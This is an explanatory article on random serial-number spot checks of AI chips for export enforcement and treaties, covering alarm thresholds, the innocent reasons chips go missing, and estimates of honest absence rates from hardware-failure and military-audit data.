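# False alarms and alarm thresholds in spot checks of AI chips

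## What is a spot check of AI chips, and when does it raise an alarm?

A spot check of AI chips is an inspection in which officials draw serial numbers at random from a list of declared chips and ask the owner to show them the matching chips. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers of the largest models need thousands of these chips at once, so tracking the chips shows roughly who is able to build such models. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Some researchers also want governments to limit AI development by treaty, which would require a way to count chips. In both settings, inspectors look for diversion, which means moving declared chips to a place, owner or use that the rules forbid.

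Checking every chip would cost too much. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated that exporters had already sent about one million controlled chips abroad. Checking a random sample is far cheaper and will very probably detect a large diversion. By their formula, if 10,000 of the million chips had been diverted, 229 checks would give 90 percent confidence of detecting the diversion.

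Even an honest owner cannot always show every chip. Chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, technicians move servers between buildings, and clerks mistype serial numbers. An inspector who asks for a chip and does not get it must therefore work out why. Much of the design of a spot check involves deciding how many missing chips the inspector should accept before suspecting the owner.

### The procedure

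The CNAS paper describes one version of the procedure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes several more. In both papers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, would carry out or oversee the checks.

A spot check starts from a registry, a list of serial numbers with the owner and location of each chip. Under the CNAS plan, owners would have to report whenever they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. BIS has no such list today. Avellar and Grunewald point out that its records come from licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips a customer has received over the years, not how many are on site now. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require customers to keep inventory logs, but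 data centres with a special BIS authorisation must keep them and report twice a year.

BIS would then draw serial numbers at random, every two weeks in the CNAS plan, so the owner could not guess which chips to keep available for inspection. Short notice also makes cheating harder, since a diverter with a month's warning could bring the missing chips back or borrow others. In one variant, BIS names a chip and the owner, instead of receiving a visit, has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald chose this short deadline because only a chip already in the country could easily meet it.

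The on-site variant is slower and more thorough. Before the visit, the operator submits an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then find the sampled chips, read their serial numbers, photograph them and compare each one with the record. Reading the stickers is not enough, because they can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, alleging that they had conspired to smuggle servers to China and had set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check credentials, look for signs of tampering and test that the equipment runs. A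 stronger check would have a powered-on chip prove its identity with the cryptographic key that its maker built into it. A replica that passes inspection is not counted as a missing chip, so no alarm threshold can catch it.

Afterwards the inspectors write a report that lists the chips they verified, any mismatches, the operator's explanations and their own recommendations.

### From a missing chip to an accusation

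Suppose inspectors ask a data centre for 300 chips and the staff can show 296. Each of the four chips they can't show counts as a discrepancy, which is any mismatch between the registry and what inspectors find, whatever its cause. A chip in the wrong building or a serial number with two digits swapped is also a discrepancy.

When inspectors find a discrepancy, they open an inquiry. They ask when the chip left, who took it and whether the operator has a receipt from the manufacturer. They ask these questions routinely, without accusing the operator of cheating.

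Unlike an inquiry, an alarm depends on the sample as a whole. Before any inspection, the parties agree on a tolerance, the largest number of missing chips in a sample that raises no alarm. Statisticians usually write it as c, so the alarm threshold is c + 1. With a tolerance of five, the data centre above faces four inquiries and no alarm. Six missing chips would have raised an alarm and moved the case past routine inquiry.

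An accusation is a formal statement that the operator broke the rules. It should come only after follow-up, because a count of missing chips does not by itself show where they went.

The existing proposals tend to merge these steps. In the CNAS plan, if an owner fails to send in a chip on time, BIS may investigate the owner and any previous owners, check the owner's facilities, or issue a temporary denial order, which cuts a company off from US exports. Officials would choose which of these to use, but the plan as written allows a sanction after one late chip. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal is more gradual. A missed deadline leads to further investigation or an on-site audit, and their inspection report allows for explanations and corrective action. Even so, a single chip is enough to start the process, and whether that counts as an inquiry or an alarm depends on whether "investigation"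 means an email to the operator or a visit to the site.

### Two ways to be wrong

A librarian who suspects theft faces the same difficulty. She picks 100 titles at random from the catalogue of a large library and looks for them on the shelves. Even if nobody has stolen anything, some books will be missing because a reader left them on a table or a colleague shelved them in the wrong place. Suppose this happens to one book in a hundred. If she raises the alarm when at least one book is missing, she will raise a false alarm in about 63 out of 100 checks of a library with no thief. If she waits until at least three are missing, that falls to about 8 in 100.

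If a thief takes five of every hundred books, the one-book rule misses the theft about once in 500 checks, while the three-book rule misses it about 6 times in 100. The three-book rule therefore greatly reduces false alarms, with a smaller increase in missed thefts. Which rule is better depends on how serious each error is for the librarian.

A false alarm is an alarm raised at an operator who has diverted no chips. The opposite error is a missed diversion, where chips have been diverted but the check raises no alarm. Inspectors express the risk of a missed diversion through the detection probability, the chance that a check raises an alarm when a stated number of chips has been diverted. With a fixed sample size, a rule that tolerates more missing chips reduces false alarms but makes missed diversions more likely, because the inspector has only a single count to judge by. A count of two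 missing chips can come from an honest operator whose sample happened to include unusually many missing chips, or from a diverter whose sample happened to include unusually few. A rule that tolerates two missing chips raises no alarm in either case. To reduce both errors at once, inspectors need a larger sample or evidence about why each chip is missing.

### Smugglers and states

People have proposed chip inspections for two purposes. Fist and Grunewald wanted to catch smuggling into China, as did Avellar and Grunewald three years later. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) had the larger aim of verifying that nobody had broken agreed rules on large training runs. In Shavit's scheme, chips would store occasional snapshots of the models they train, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*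 (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveyed ways for states to check one another's compliance, including inspections of data centres. Later in 2025 MIRI published a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, which it has since revised. Under the draft, states would bring their AI chips into declared facilities open to monitoring.

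Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export enforcement could serve as a trial for such agreements. The physical routine would carry over fairly well, but inspectors would face a different kind of opponent. A smuggler is typically a reseller or a front company, and the United States can deny it licences, fine it or indict its managers under US law. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could order its officials to falsify the registry, delay inspectors at the gate and vouch for forged receipts. Mistakes would also be more serious, because a false alarm at a company may hold up its next delivery, while one between rival governments could damage the agreement itself.

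A scheme's purpose also affects how many diverted chips it should be designed to detect, which inspectors call the quantity of concern. CNAS set this at 10,000 chips for the sampling programme, roughly what a large AI cluster needs, although the same paper gives an ideal limit on smuggling of tens or hundreds of chips a year. Spot checks at the proposed rate would not detect losses that small. They also cannot find chips that never entered the registry. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, relied heavily on routine facility inspections in its early years, and that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme.

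The proposals offer much less on false alarms. The CNAS formula for the number of checks has no term for chips that go missing from honest owners. The paper discusses hardware failure at some length, but only to argue that data centres replace broken chips so often that removing a few more for inspection would cause little disruption. Avellar and Grunewald make the same argument with newer data. But an inspector may also fail to find a chip that a technician has replaced. Avellar and Grunewald's steps for on-site checks and return requests don't specify how many chips an honest owner may be missing, and the treaty proposals also focus mostly on catching cheats.

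This gap may be tolerable for export enforcement. CNAS proposed about 500 checks a year for a stock of one million chips, and at that number officials could investigate each missing chip individually. It proposed about 5,000 checks a year once the stock reaches ten million, and at that scale a rule for sorting trivial cases from serious ones starts to look necessary.

### The law in December 2026

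No treaty provides for inspections of AI chips, but American officials make a modest number of end-use checks, visiting foreign buyers of controlled goods, usually after delivery, to confirm that the goods arrived and serve their stated purpose. BIS made about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, according to CNAS, covering many goods besides chips. Avellar and Grunewald judged in 2026 that BIS still lacked the money and technology to carry out its existing methods properly.

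The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would have BIS require exporters to secure their AI chips against diversion. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible means. The office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at $12 million through 2031, to write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. That list doesn't include government inspections, and CNAS estimated that its own programme of random checks alone would cost about $11 million a year. Exporters and their customers would therefore probably be responsible for any audits under the act.

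By August the Chip Security Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, despite opposition from the White House and the technology industry (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the final defence package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day that the act was among them and that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed before going into the package. As of 5 December the act was not law. Nvidia, meanwhile, had announced that it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track the chips for US government audits.

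Even if the act passes, it may not produce spot checks. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the short critique *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text asks only for "periodic" audits. Audits on a fixed timetable would count as periodic, and a diverter could prepare for them. Rehman also regrets that the registry, a record of each chip's location and user, is optional.

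The nearest thing to an alarm rule is in the version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June for the House defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under that text, the Commerce Department could require a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that "any" covered chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Read literally, this sets the threshold at one chip once the grace period ends, so a dead chip that no longer responds to a location signal could trigger a report. The department would have a year from enactment to write the final rule, which would have to set the length of the grace period and say whether a repair receipt is enough to close a case.

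## Why might a sampled chip be missing when nobody has cheated?

A chip may break, move to another building, change owners or be scrapped, and any of these events can make its registry entry wrong. The resulting absence may last a few hours or be permanent. Many of these events affect only one chip, but some affect every chip in a server, so a single event can account for several missing chips in the same sample. Almost all of them should be documented somewhere.

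### The numbers on a chip

An AI chip has several identifiers, the first of which is set at the factory. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, by the blogger nacicankaya, describes this electronic chip ID, a code that manufacturers burn into tiny fuses in the silicon. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on that wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board, but a clerk filling in a registry would have little reason to look for it.

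A registry would more likely use the serial number printed on the board that carries the silicon. Nvidia defines this number as unique and unchangeable, and its management software, nvidia-smi, reports it for each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of processor Nvidia sells as an AI chip). The software also reports another unique code, the UUID, which does not match any physical label. It lists part numbers, which identify a model rather than an individual unit, and the serial number of the chassis, the case that holds the chip. GPUs on the same board may share a board serial number.

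These numbers are easy to mix up. If an operator fills the registry with UUIDs and an inspector compares them with printed labels, every chip on the site will fail the check although none has moved. Typing errors usually affect one chip at a time. Nvidia's guide to finding serial numbers (2023) shows sample readouts with 13-digit numbers, and two chips in the same server differ only in the last four digits. Some of the numbers begin with zeros, which a spreadsheet will drop if it reads the entry as a quantity. In another sample, a GPU and the baseboard, the large circuit board that holds a server's GPUs, have separate records with the same serial number. That may be a placeholder, but a clerk who copied such a list could enter one number for two pieces of equipment.

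Confusion over position numbers can also lead to a missing chip. Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* includes a table that translates between three ways of numbering the eight GPU positions in one server. The chip in socket 2 is in slot 24 in Lenovo's management software and is module 2 in Nvidia's. Dell's support article *PowerEdge* explains how to work out which slot holds a failing GPU when the hardware looks undamaged, since Nvidia's readout is of limited help. A technician who gets the slot wrong pulls a healthy chip, and the shipping note may then show one serial number while the box contains another.

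### When a chip breaks

Two Nvidia engineers, Hoffman and Smith (2026), note in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that in a fleet of 10,000 or more GPUs, a failure rate of just 0.01 percent means a failure every day.

A faulty chip usually stays in its machine at first. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google handles hardware errors. When monitoring software detects an error, it takes the whole machine offline for many hours of stress tests. A machine has more than 100 replaceable parts, so the fault may be in a cable or a power supply. A technician reconnects or swaps the suspect part, and the machine is tested again. If several rounds of repair fail, expert technicians take over. An H100 server commonly holds eight chips, so one bad cable can take all eight offline. An inspector on site would still find the chips in their sockets, but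 none of them would respond to a check over the network.

Other operators work in a similar way. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's repairs range from a software reboot to handing the machine to its vendor, and a repaired machine must pass 2 to 2.5 hours of tests before it returns to use. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) simulates automated repairs that take 30 minutes and manual repairs that take three days, though these figures are illustrative. The simulation also allows for operators blaming the wrong server and retiring servers that fail too often.

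Diagnosing a fault can involve moving chips between servers in the same building. Before customers ask to return a GPU, Nvidia wants evidence that the fault lies in the GPU and not in the machine around it. Under Nvidia's *RMA Process* (return material authorisation, the maker's permission to send a part back), customers should refit the suspect board, try a known good board in its place and, if possible, install the suspect board in a different machine. Someone who follows this advice and doesn't update the log may leave two chips in servers where the registry does not list them.

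### Why the old number does not come back

If the chip itself is faulty, the customer has to return it. Nvidia starts a return only after one of its support engineers confirms that it is needed, and the customer can then follow the case in an online portal. For GPUs in other companies' servers, Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* (2025) directs customers to the server maker for a replacement, so Dell or Lenovo may have the paperwork instead.

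A replacement part often arrives before the faulty one leaves. Under Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), which cover its own DGX servers, Nvidia ships a new part within one business day of approving the return. The customer must then hand the old part to the carrier within ten days of the new part's delivery or pay for the new part.

Suppose chip A fails and its replacement, chip B, arrives a week later. A technician installs B and boxes up A, which a carrier collects after another week. Until then the site holds both chips, with A in a storeroom. Afterwards it holds only B, which has its own serial number and may not yet be in the registry. The serial number belongs to the board, so A's number leaves the site permanently even though B fills the socket. Every later spot check that draws A will find it missing until someone removes its registry entry. If an operator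 never reports replacements, these outdated entries accumulate each year even though every server is complete.

On some systems, one fault can remove eight chips at once. Dell's instructions for servers with Nvidia's older A100 chips tell technicians to leave all the GPUs on a faulty baseboard, because the replacement board comes with eight new ones. Up to seven working chips may therefore be removed along with the one that failed. For the H100, Dell has technicians replace only the failed GPU.

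The old serial number does not always disappear. *No Trouble Found RMA*, from the server builder Exxact, covers returned equipment that passes all of the company's tests. Exxact may update the software and send the same equipment back with the same serial number. A returned chip's number could also reappear with a different customer, because Nvidia's DGX terms allow refurbished units as replacements. If nobody has corrected the registry, the second customer holds a chip that the registry assigns to the first.

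Owners keep some failed parts. Nvidia can waive the duty to return a part, and under its *Value Add Support Services*, customers can pay to keep eligible parts that may hold sensitive data. The owner may store such a part in a locked cupboard, where an inspector can see it, or destroy it, leaving only paperwork.

### Spares, transfers and sales

Working chips move as well. Operators keep spare servers so that a job can continue when a machine fails. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a chip research firm's tool for comparing GPU rental costs, reports that experienced cloud providers keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers as spares. When a provider swaps a spare into a customer's cluster, the rack map is out of date within minutes. Some DGX customers also buy spares and manage them on site. A spare chip in a storeroom is still at the declared address, but inspectors will miss it if they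 look only in the racks.

Transfers between sites take longer and usually involve whole servers or shipments. Chips in a truck or a customs warehouse may be out of reach for days or weeks. Their location cannot be checked over a network either, because, as Avellar and Grunewald note, such checks work only after someone has installed and connected the chip. Nvidia requires customers to report when they relocate equipment under a support contract, so that it has the correct address for delivering replacements on time. Its support records can therefore confirm a move that the registry has missed.

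A sampled chip may be missing because its owner lawfully sold it. Some buyers get their chips from Nvidia or a server maker, but others go through a distributor and then one of many small resellers, so several companies may handle a chip before anyone uses it. Nvidia's support contracts end when the product is transferred to another party, and a second-hand buyer may never deal with Nvidia. The best evidence of the sale is then the seller's invoice and the buyer's receipt. Leased equipment goes back to the leasing company in batches when the contract ends. If the registry lists the leasing company as the owner but the former customer's building as the location, inspectors will go to the wrong address and find empty racks.

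Under a rule like the one CNAS proposed, an owner who reports a resale late has broken a reporting duty but may not have diverted anything. A spot check cannot distinguish late reporting from diversion.

### Scrap, fire and theft

Operators usually dispose of old servers in bulk. An operator that replaces a generation of chips may send hundreds to a recycler in one week, and the recycler should issue a certificate that lists what it destroyed. If the certificate gives only the weight or the number of pallets, inspectors cannot use it to confirm which serial numbers were destroyed. A fire or flood can also destroy many chips at once, but it leaves insurance files and often the damaged hardware.

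Theft differs from the other causes because the chips may have gone to a forbidden buyer. The owner hasn't diverted them, so accusing the owner of cheating would be a false alarm, but inspectors still need to trace the chips. A police report or insurance claim is much stronger evidence of theft if it was made before the spot check than after it.

### Late and faulty records

Even accurate reports go out of date between updates. If a registry is updated monthly, a chip that moves on the second day of the month may be listed at its old address for four weeks. With the twice-yearly reports that BIS requires of some data centres, the gap can reach six months. Commercial contracts allow similar delays. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support* terms, Nvidia and the customer update the list of covered products through an annual inventory audit, and customers submit the details within 15 days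 after the end of the year. A server bought in January may therefore go uncounted for almost a year, even though Nvidia charges by that count and has a financial reason to keep it current.

Duplicate entries can fill the registry with chips that don't exist. Suppose the server maker registers a chip when it ships, and the buyer registers the same chip on arrival but swaps two digits. The registry now lists two chips, and nobody can show an inspector the second one. Most data-entry errors affect a single serial number, but a clerk who uploads a delivery list under the wrong site will make every chip in that delivery appear to be missing.

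An entry like this remains until somebody corrects it. Correcting it is often easy, because the number with misplaced digits will closely match the number of a chip that is in the rack and on the original delivery list.

### Chips that are present but hard to check

A chip can be in the right socket and still fail a spot check because the inspector cannot confirm which chip it is. The printed label is inside the server. Dell's procedure for reaching an H100 is to shut down and unplug the server, remove the fans and slide out the GPU tray, which takes two people to carry. Lenovo requires a trained technician, two people and a lift that can hold 181 kilograms. On a liquid-cooled model, Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU complex* requires a special service kit for the water loop, so a site without one cannot properly open the server that day.

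Operators also have a financial reason to refuse. Wen and colleagues point out that one failed machine often halts an entire large training run and leaves thousands of other chips idle. An operator may reasonably ask inspectors to wait for the next maintenance window. The same obstacles could make an honest owner miss the deadline for shipping a chip to an embassy.

Software can read a chip's serial number without anyone opening the server, but this sometimes fails. Nvidia warns that some servers have no management controller, the small built-in computer that reports on the hardware, and that some controllers cannot list a GPU's serial number. The main operating system can also report it, but only while the chip responds. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the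 University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. In one type of error the GPU "falls off the bus", meaning the server loses contact with it, and staff must reset the GPU or restart the machine. In another incident a control processor on the GPU stalled, and it took 23 hours to clear the server of jobs and restart it. Delta also had eight system-wide outages in the period, one of which began when a tornado disturbed the power supply. An electronic spot check during one of these outages might have recorded every chip at the site as missing.

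A dead chip with a damaged label is the hardest of these cases, because the inspector can't get its number from the sticker or the software. The inspector must then rely on indirect evidence, such as a delivery list that accounts for every other chip in the server.

### The causes compared

The repair entries in the table are based on makers' terms and operators' accounts, while the entries for customs, leases, scrap and theft are estimates from ordinary commercial practice.

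| Cause | How long the chip is missing | Single chips or groups | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and repair on site | Hours to days | Often a whole server | Work order, test logs |
| Return and replacement | For good | One chip, or eight with some boards | Return case, shipping record, new serial number |
| Return with no fault found | Days to weeks | One chip or server | Test report, same number on return |
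| Failed chip kept by its owner | No longer in use, but the owner can show it unless destroyed | Mostly single | Waiver or retention contract, the chip itself |
| Move to spares or another rack | Minutes to months | One chip or server | Asset log, rack map |
| Transfer between sites, customs | Days to weeks | Whole shipments | Waybill, customs entry, receiving log |
| Resale or end of lease | For good | Usually batches | Invoice or lease, new holder's receipt |
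| Scrap, fire or flood | For good | Usually batches | Recycler's certificate, insurance file, remains |
| Theft | Until recovered | Servers or shipments | Police report, insurance claim |
| Mistyped or duplicate entry | Until corrected | Usually single | Near-identical number in the rack, delivery list |
| Wrong type of identifier | Until corrected | A delivery or a whole site | Software readout that links the two numbers |
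| Registry not yet updated | Up to one reporting period | Either | Local log dated before the check |
| Server that staff cannot open | Until the next maintenance window | Whole server | Job schedule, serial numbers read by software |
| Unreadable label | Until software reads the number | Single | Software readout, delivery list |
| Chip that does not respond | Hours to days, or for good if dead | One chip, a server or a site | Error log, chip still in its socket |

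## What share of an honest operator's chips will be missing?

The honest absence rate, q, is the share of an honest operator's registered chips that the operator cannot show on the day of a check. Nobody has published a value of q for a fleet of AI chips under inspection. Any estimate has to start from the parts of q, some of which have been measured only in other fields.

The parts add up as follows:

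q = r × T + e + m

The yearly removal rate, r, is the share of chips that leave their registered place in a year because of a fault. T is the average time, in years, that a chip's registry entry then stays wrong. The share of entries that contain a mistake, such as a mistyped serial number, is e, and m is the share of chips that have lawfully moved or changed hands while the registry still shows the old place or owner.

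Suppose an operator with 10,000 chips sends away 100 of them a year, each for a tenth of a year. On an average day ten chips are away, which is 0.1 percent of the fleet. The average number away is the number sent away per year times the average time away in years. This is Little's law from queueing theory, and it holds for long-run averages whether the failures come evenly or in bursts. A repaired chip counts as missing until it returns, and a replaced chip until somebody deletes its old number from the registry.

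### How many chips leave in a year

The most direct count comes from Delta, the University of Illinois supercomputer. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed 448 A100 chips for 895 days and 608 H100 chips for 146 days. Staff replaced four A100s because they would not start up and two H100s because of memory faults. Six replacements in 11.7 million chip-hours, or about 1,340 chip-years, is a rate of about 0.45 percent a year. Avellar and Grunewald derive the same figure from the study.

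If chips fail independently of each other, six replacements are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.16 to 1 percent a year, with 95 percent confidence. The replacement rate was 0.8 percent for the H100s and 0.4 percent for the A100s, but two H100 replacements are too few to show that the newer chips need replacing more often.

A commercial operator may also lose more chips than Delta did. The count leaves out the testing period before Delta's A100s went into regular service. During testing, staff replaced defective hardware and errors were about ten times as frequent. In their earlier paper on Delta, Cui and colleagues reported that one type of serious memory error had affected six of 848 chips, mostly during testing, and that staff had probably replaced them. That would be 0.7 percent of the chips, more than a year's worth of replacements at the later rate. A newly opened data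 centre may therefore have an unusually high q. Delta's chips were also in use only about half the time, and liquid cooling kept them near 40°C on average, whereas a company training a large model keeps its chips busy for weeks. Delta's H100s come in a module that joins each one to an Nvidia CPU, so they may not fail at the same rate as H100s in ordinary servers.

### Why an interrupted training run is not a missing chip

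In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 language model on a much larger cluster, with up to 16,384 H100s. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the high-bandwidth memory packaged with each GPU. At that rate, a year would bring about 6 interruptions from faulty GPUs per 100 chips, or about 9 with the memory faults included. If Meta had lost a chip in every one of those interruptions, r would be 6 or 9 percent, many times the Delta rate.

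They probably did not, because an error on one chip can stop the whole run even if the chip works again a minute later. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering quickly from such stops, separates failures that need a reset, repair or replacement from those after which the same chips can continue. It cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes was enough for 73 percent. Resets and reboots fix many of the rest. Delta logged 16,642 critical errors in the period that produced its six replacements. More than 10,000 of these were memory-addressing errors, which a user's faulty program can cause, but the others still come to about 1,000 for each chip replaced.

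One bad machine can also interrupt a run many times. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven machines. However, staff may remove a chip that never interrupted a run, for example because it failed a health test in a spare server. An interruption count is therefore a rough guide to the upper end of r, not a strict ceiling.

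The newer Meta job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, and the Llama 3 run had about 3.8, assuming eight chips to a server. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classify, faulty GPU computation caused 50 and high-bandwidth memory caused 155. If the newer job also had eight chips to a server, those two causes produced about 3 interruptions per 100 chips a year, a third of the Llama 3 rate for the same causes. Another 122 interruptions came from devices on the servers' internal connections, some of which were GPUs. Counting all of these would raise the newer job's rate to about 5.

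This improvement is weak evidence of how many chips Meta removed. Salpekar and colleagues credit the drop in faulty GPU computation partly to "aggressive isolation" of malfunctioning GPUs. An isolated GPU may sit idle in its server, or a technician may send it back. If Meta's staff now pull suspect chips earlier, interruptions could fall while removals rise.

Data on a newer generation of chips have the same limitation. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the software company Lablup, lists 17 failures in 55 days in a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. Ten produced GPU error codes, equivalent to about 13 per 100 chips a year. Nvidia's prescribed response to each of the ten is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the machine, so no chip may have left the building. Operators also excluded servers from large jobs when the servers misbehaved or ran slowly, and three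 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of these exclusions.

The highest failure rate comes from *ReviveMoE* (2026), another paper on recovery from hardware faults. It cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, which would be 24 to 60 percent over a year, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. This rate is also the hardest to interpret, because the paper doesn't specify what it is a percentage of. If IBM was counting servers, many of the faults may have been in cables, disks or power supplies. The rate still matters for q, because sending a server away for repair also removes its healthy chips. If each of Delta's replacements had required sending an eight-chip server off site, r would have been 3.6 percent instead of 0.45 percent.

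In the 2023 CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald guessed about 5 percent a year, which is between the rates from the Delta replacements and the Llama 3 interruptions. The Delta figure is better evidence for r because it is a count of chips removed from their sockets. But it comes from one university machine, so it is unlikely to match every commercial fleet.

### How long the registry stays wrong

Measurements of T are harder to find. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a training platform that used between 1,688 and 2,144 accelerators from March to early August 2025. Its engineers say the main bottleneck in repairing a server is the outside companies that service the accelerators. However, their analysis of recovery times assumes that replacement machines are available at once, so it leaves out the wait. The 30 days in the next example is an assumption that allows time for a repaired chip to come back, or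 for somebody to remove a replaced chip's number from the registry.

If each missing chip stays missing for 30 days, then at Delta's rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 0.04 percent of chips are missing on an average day (0.45 × 30/365). At 9 percent a year, the share is 0.74 percent. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, that is about 37 missing chips at the lower rate and about 740 at the higher rate.

If nobody updates the serial numbers of replaced chips, the missing share grows each year by roughly the full replacement rate. The table compares the two situations. Its last two columns track the serial numbers originally on the registry and assume a constant removal rate.

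| Yearly removal rate | Origin of the rate | Missing, if entries stay wrong for 30 days | Missing after one year without updates | Missing after three years without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | Replacements on Delta | 0.04% | 0.45% | 1.3% |
| 3% | GPU and memory interruptions in Meta's newer job | 0.25% | 3% | 9% |
| 5% | CNAS guess | 0.41% | 5% | 14% |
| 9% | GPU and memory interruptions in the Llama 3 run | 0.74% | 9% | 25% |

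If an operator doesn't update its registry for a year, the missing share will be twelve times as large as it would be with a 30-day delay. An operator with hardware as reliable as Delta's and a registry untouched for three years would have a larger share of its chips missing than an operator that saw 9 percent of its chips leave each year but corrected its registry every month.

The share of chips that appear missing also depends on how inspectors check, because a check over the network counts chips as missing if they are present but not responding. Delta lost 5,700 server-hours to GPU downtime, about 0.2 percent of the roughly 2.8 million hours in the study. Cui and colleagues estimate 0.6 to 0.7 percent by assuming that every critical error takes a server out of service. By either estimate, if chips leave at Delta's rate and the registry records their departure within 30 days, far more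 chips would be unresponsive on the network than absent from the building. A network check would therefore need a higher q, or a second attempt the next day.

### What military records show about errors and delays

The closest evidence for e and m comes from weapons. The US Department of Defense (DoD) keeps a database, by serial number, of sensitive items it sends abroad, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. In peacetime, officials are supposed to count each item within 90 days of its entry in the database and then once a year. Auditors have checked how well this works in Ukraine and Israel.

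Ukraine's records were poor at first. The DoD Inspector General (2024) reported in January 2024 that serial-number checks were overdue on 59 percent of the monitored weapons by value as of June 2023. Weapons with overdue checks were not necessarily missing, and the military news site Task & Purpose pointed out that the report had not examined whether anyone had diverted the weapons. By May 2024, the share of items with overdue checks had fallen from 60 to 12 percent, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024).

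Much of the improvement came from updating records. Ukraine's forces began to send quarterly lists of weapons they had fired or lost, and American officials marked those weapons as inactive, which removed them from the overdue list. Of the items reported as expended, lost or destroyed in the list for early 2024, 49 percent were already gone by October 2023, some perhaps as early as February 2022. Entries for weapons that are gone resemble serial numbers that stay on record after the chips have been replaced.

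Ukrainian forces also made the opposite error, recording 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended and later listing them as on hand. The public version of the report omits the size of the total stock, so readers cannot calculate an error rate. Wrongly removing a working chip from a registry would not raise q, because spot checks select only chips still on the list, but inspectors would no longer be able to select that chip.

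Officials recorded direct American deliveries in the database fairly quickly. In a sample of 141 items sent between April 2023 and February 2024, they entered 137 within 45 days of transfer, including 100 within a week. By then the armed services were supplying serial numbers before shipment, much as a chip maker could do for a registry.

Records were much worse for weapons that reached Ukraine through another country. Of 175 such items that the DoD Inspector General sampled, 52, or 30 percent, had no inventory data, and officials had entered 50 only after a Ukrainian count or the late arrival of the transfer papers. The American offices in the donor countries often did not know that a shipment had left. In one case the database listed missiles and launcher parts that an official in the donor country believed had never been sent. A reseller who cancels an order could likewise leave a chip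 registry listing chips that were never delivered.

Records can also get worse. Defense News (2025) reported that the Pentagon had records for only 44 percent of the monitored items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 percent before the war in Gaza. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Dayton Daily News describes the 44 percent as a share of the items available for inspection, so weapons out of the inspectors' reach may not explain the gap.

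None of these percentages can be used as an estimate of e. An item without inventory data has not been counted, and it may be in the right depot. Soldiers also fire missiles and lose equipment in battle, while chips stay in racks and can usually report their own serial numbers. The comparison is more useful for showing how records fail when several organisations have to report to each other. Chips that pass through distributors and small resellers probably face the problem that the inspector general found with third-country weapons, and a registry that depends on foreign owners' reports could be just as slow to remove outdated entries.

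### Adding the parts together

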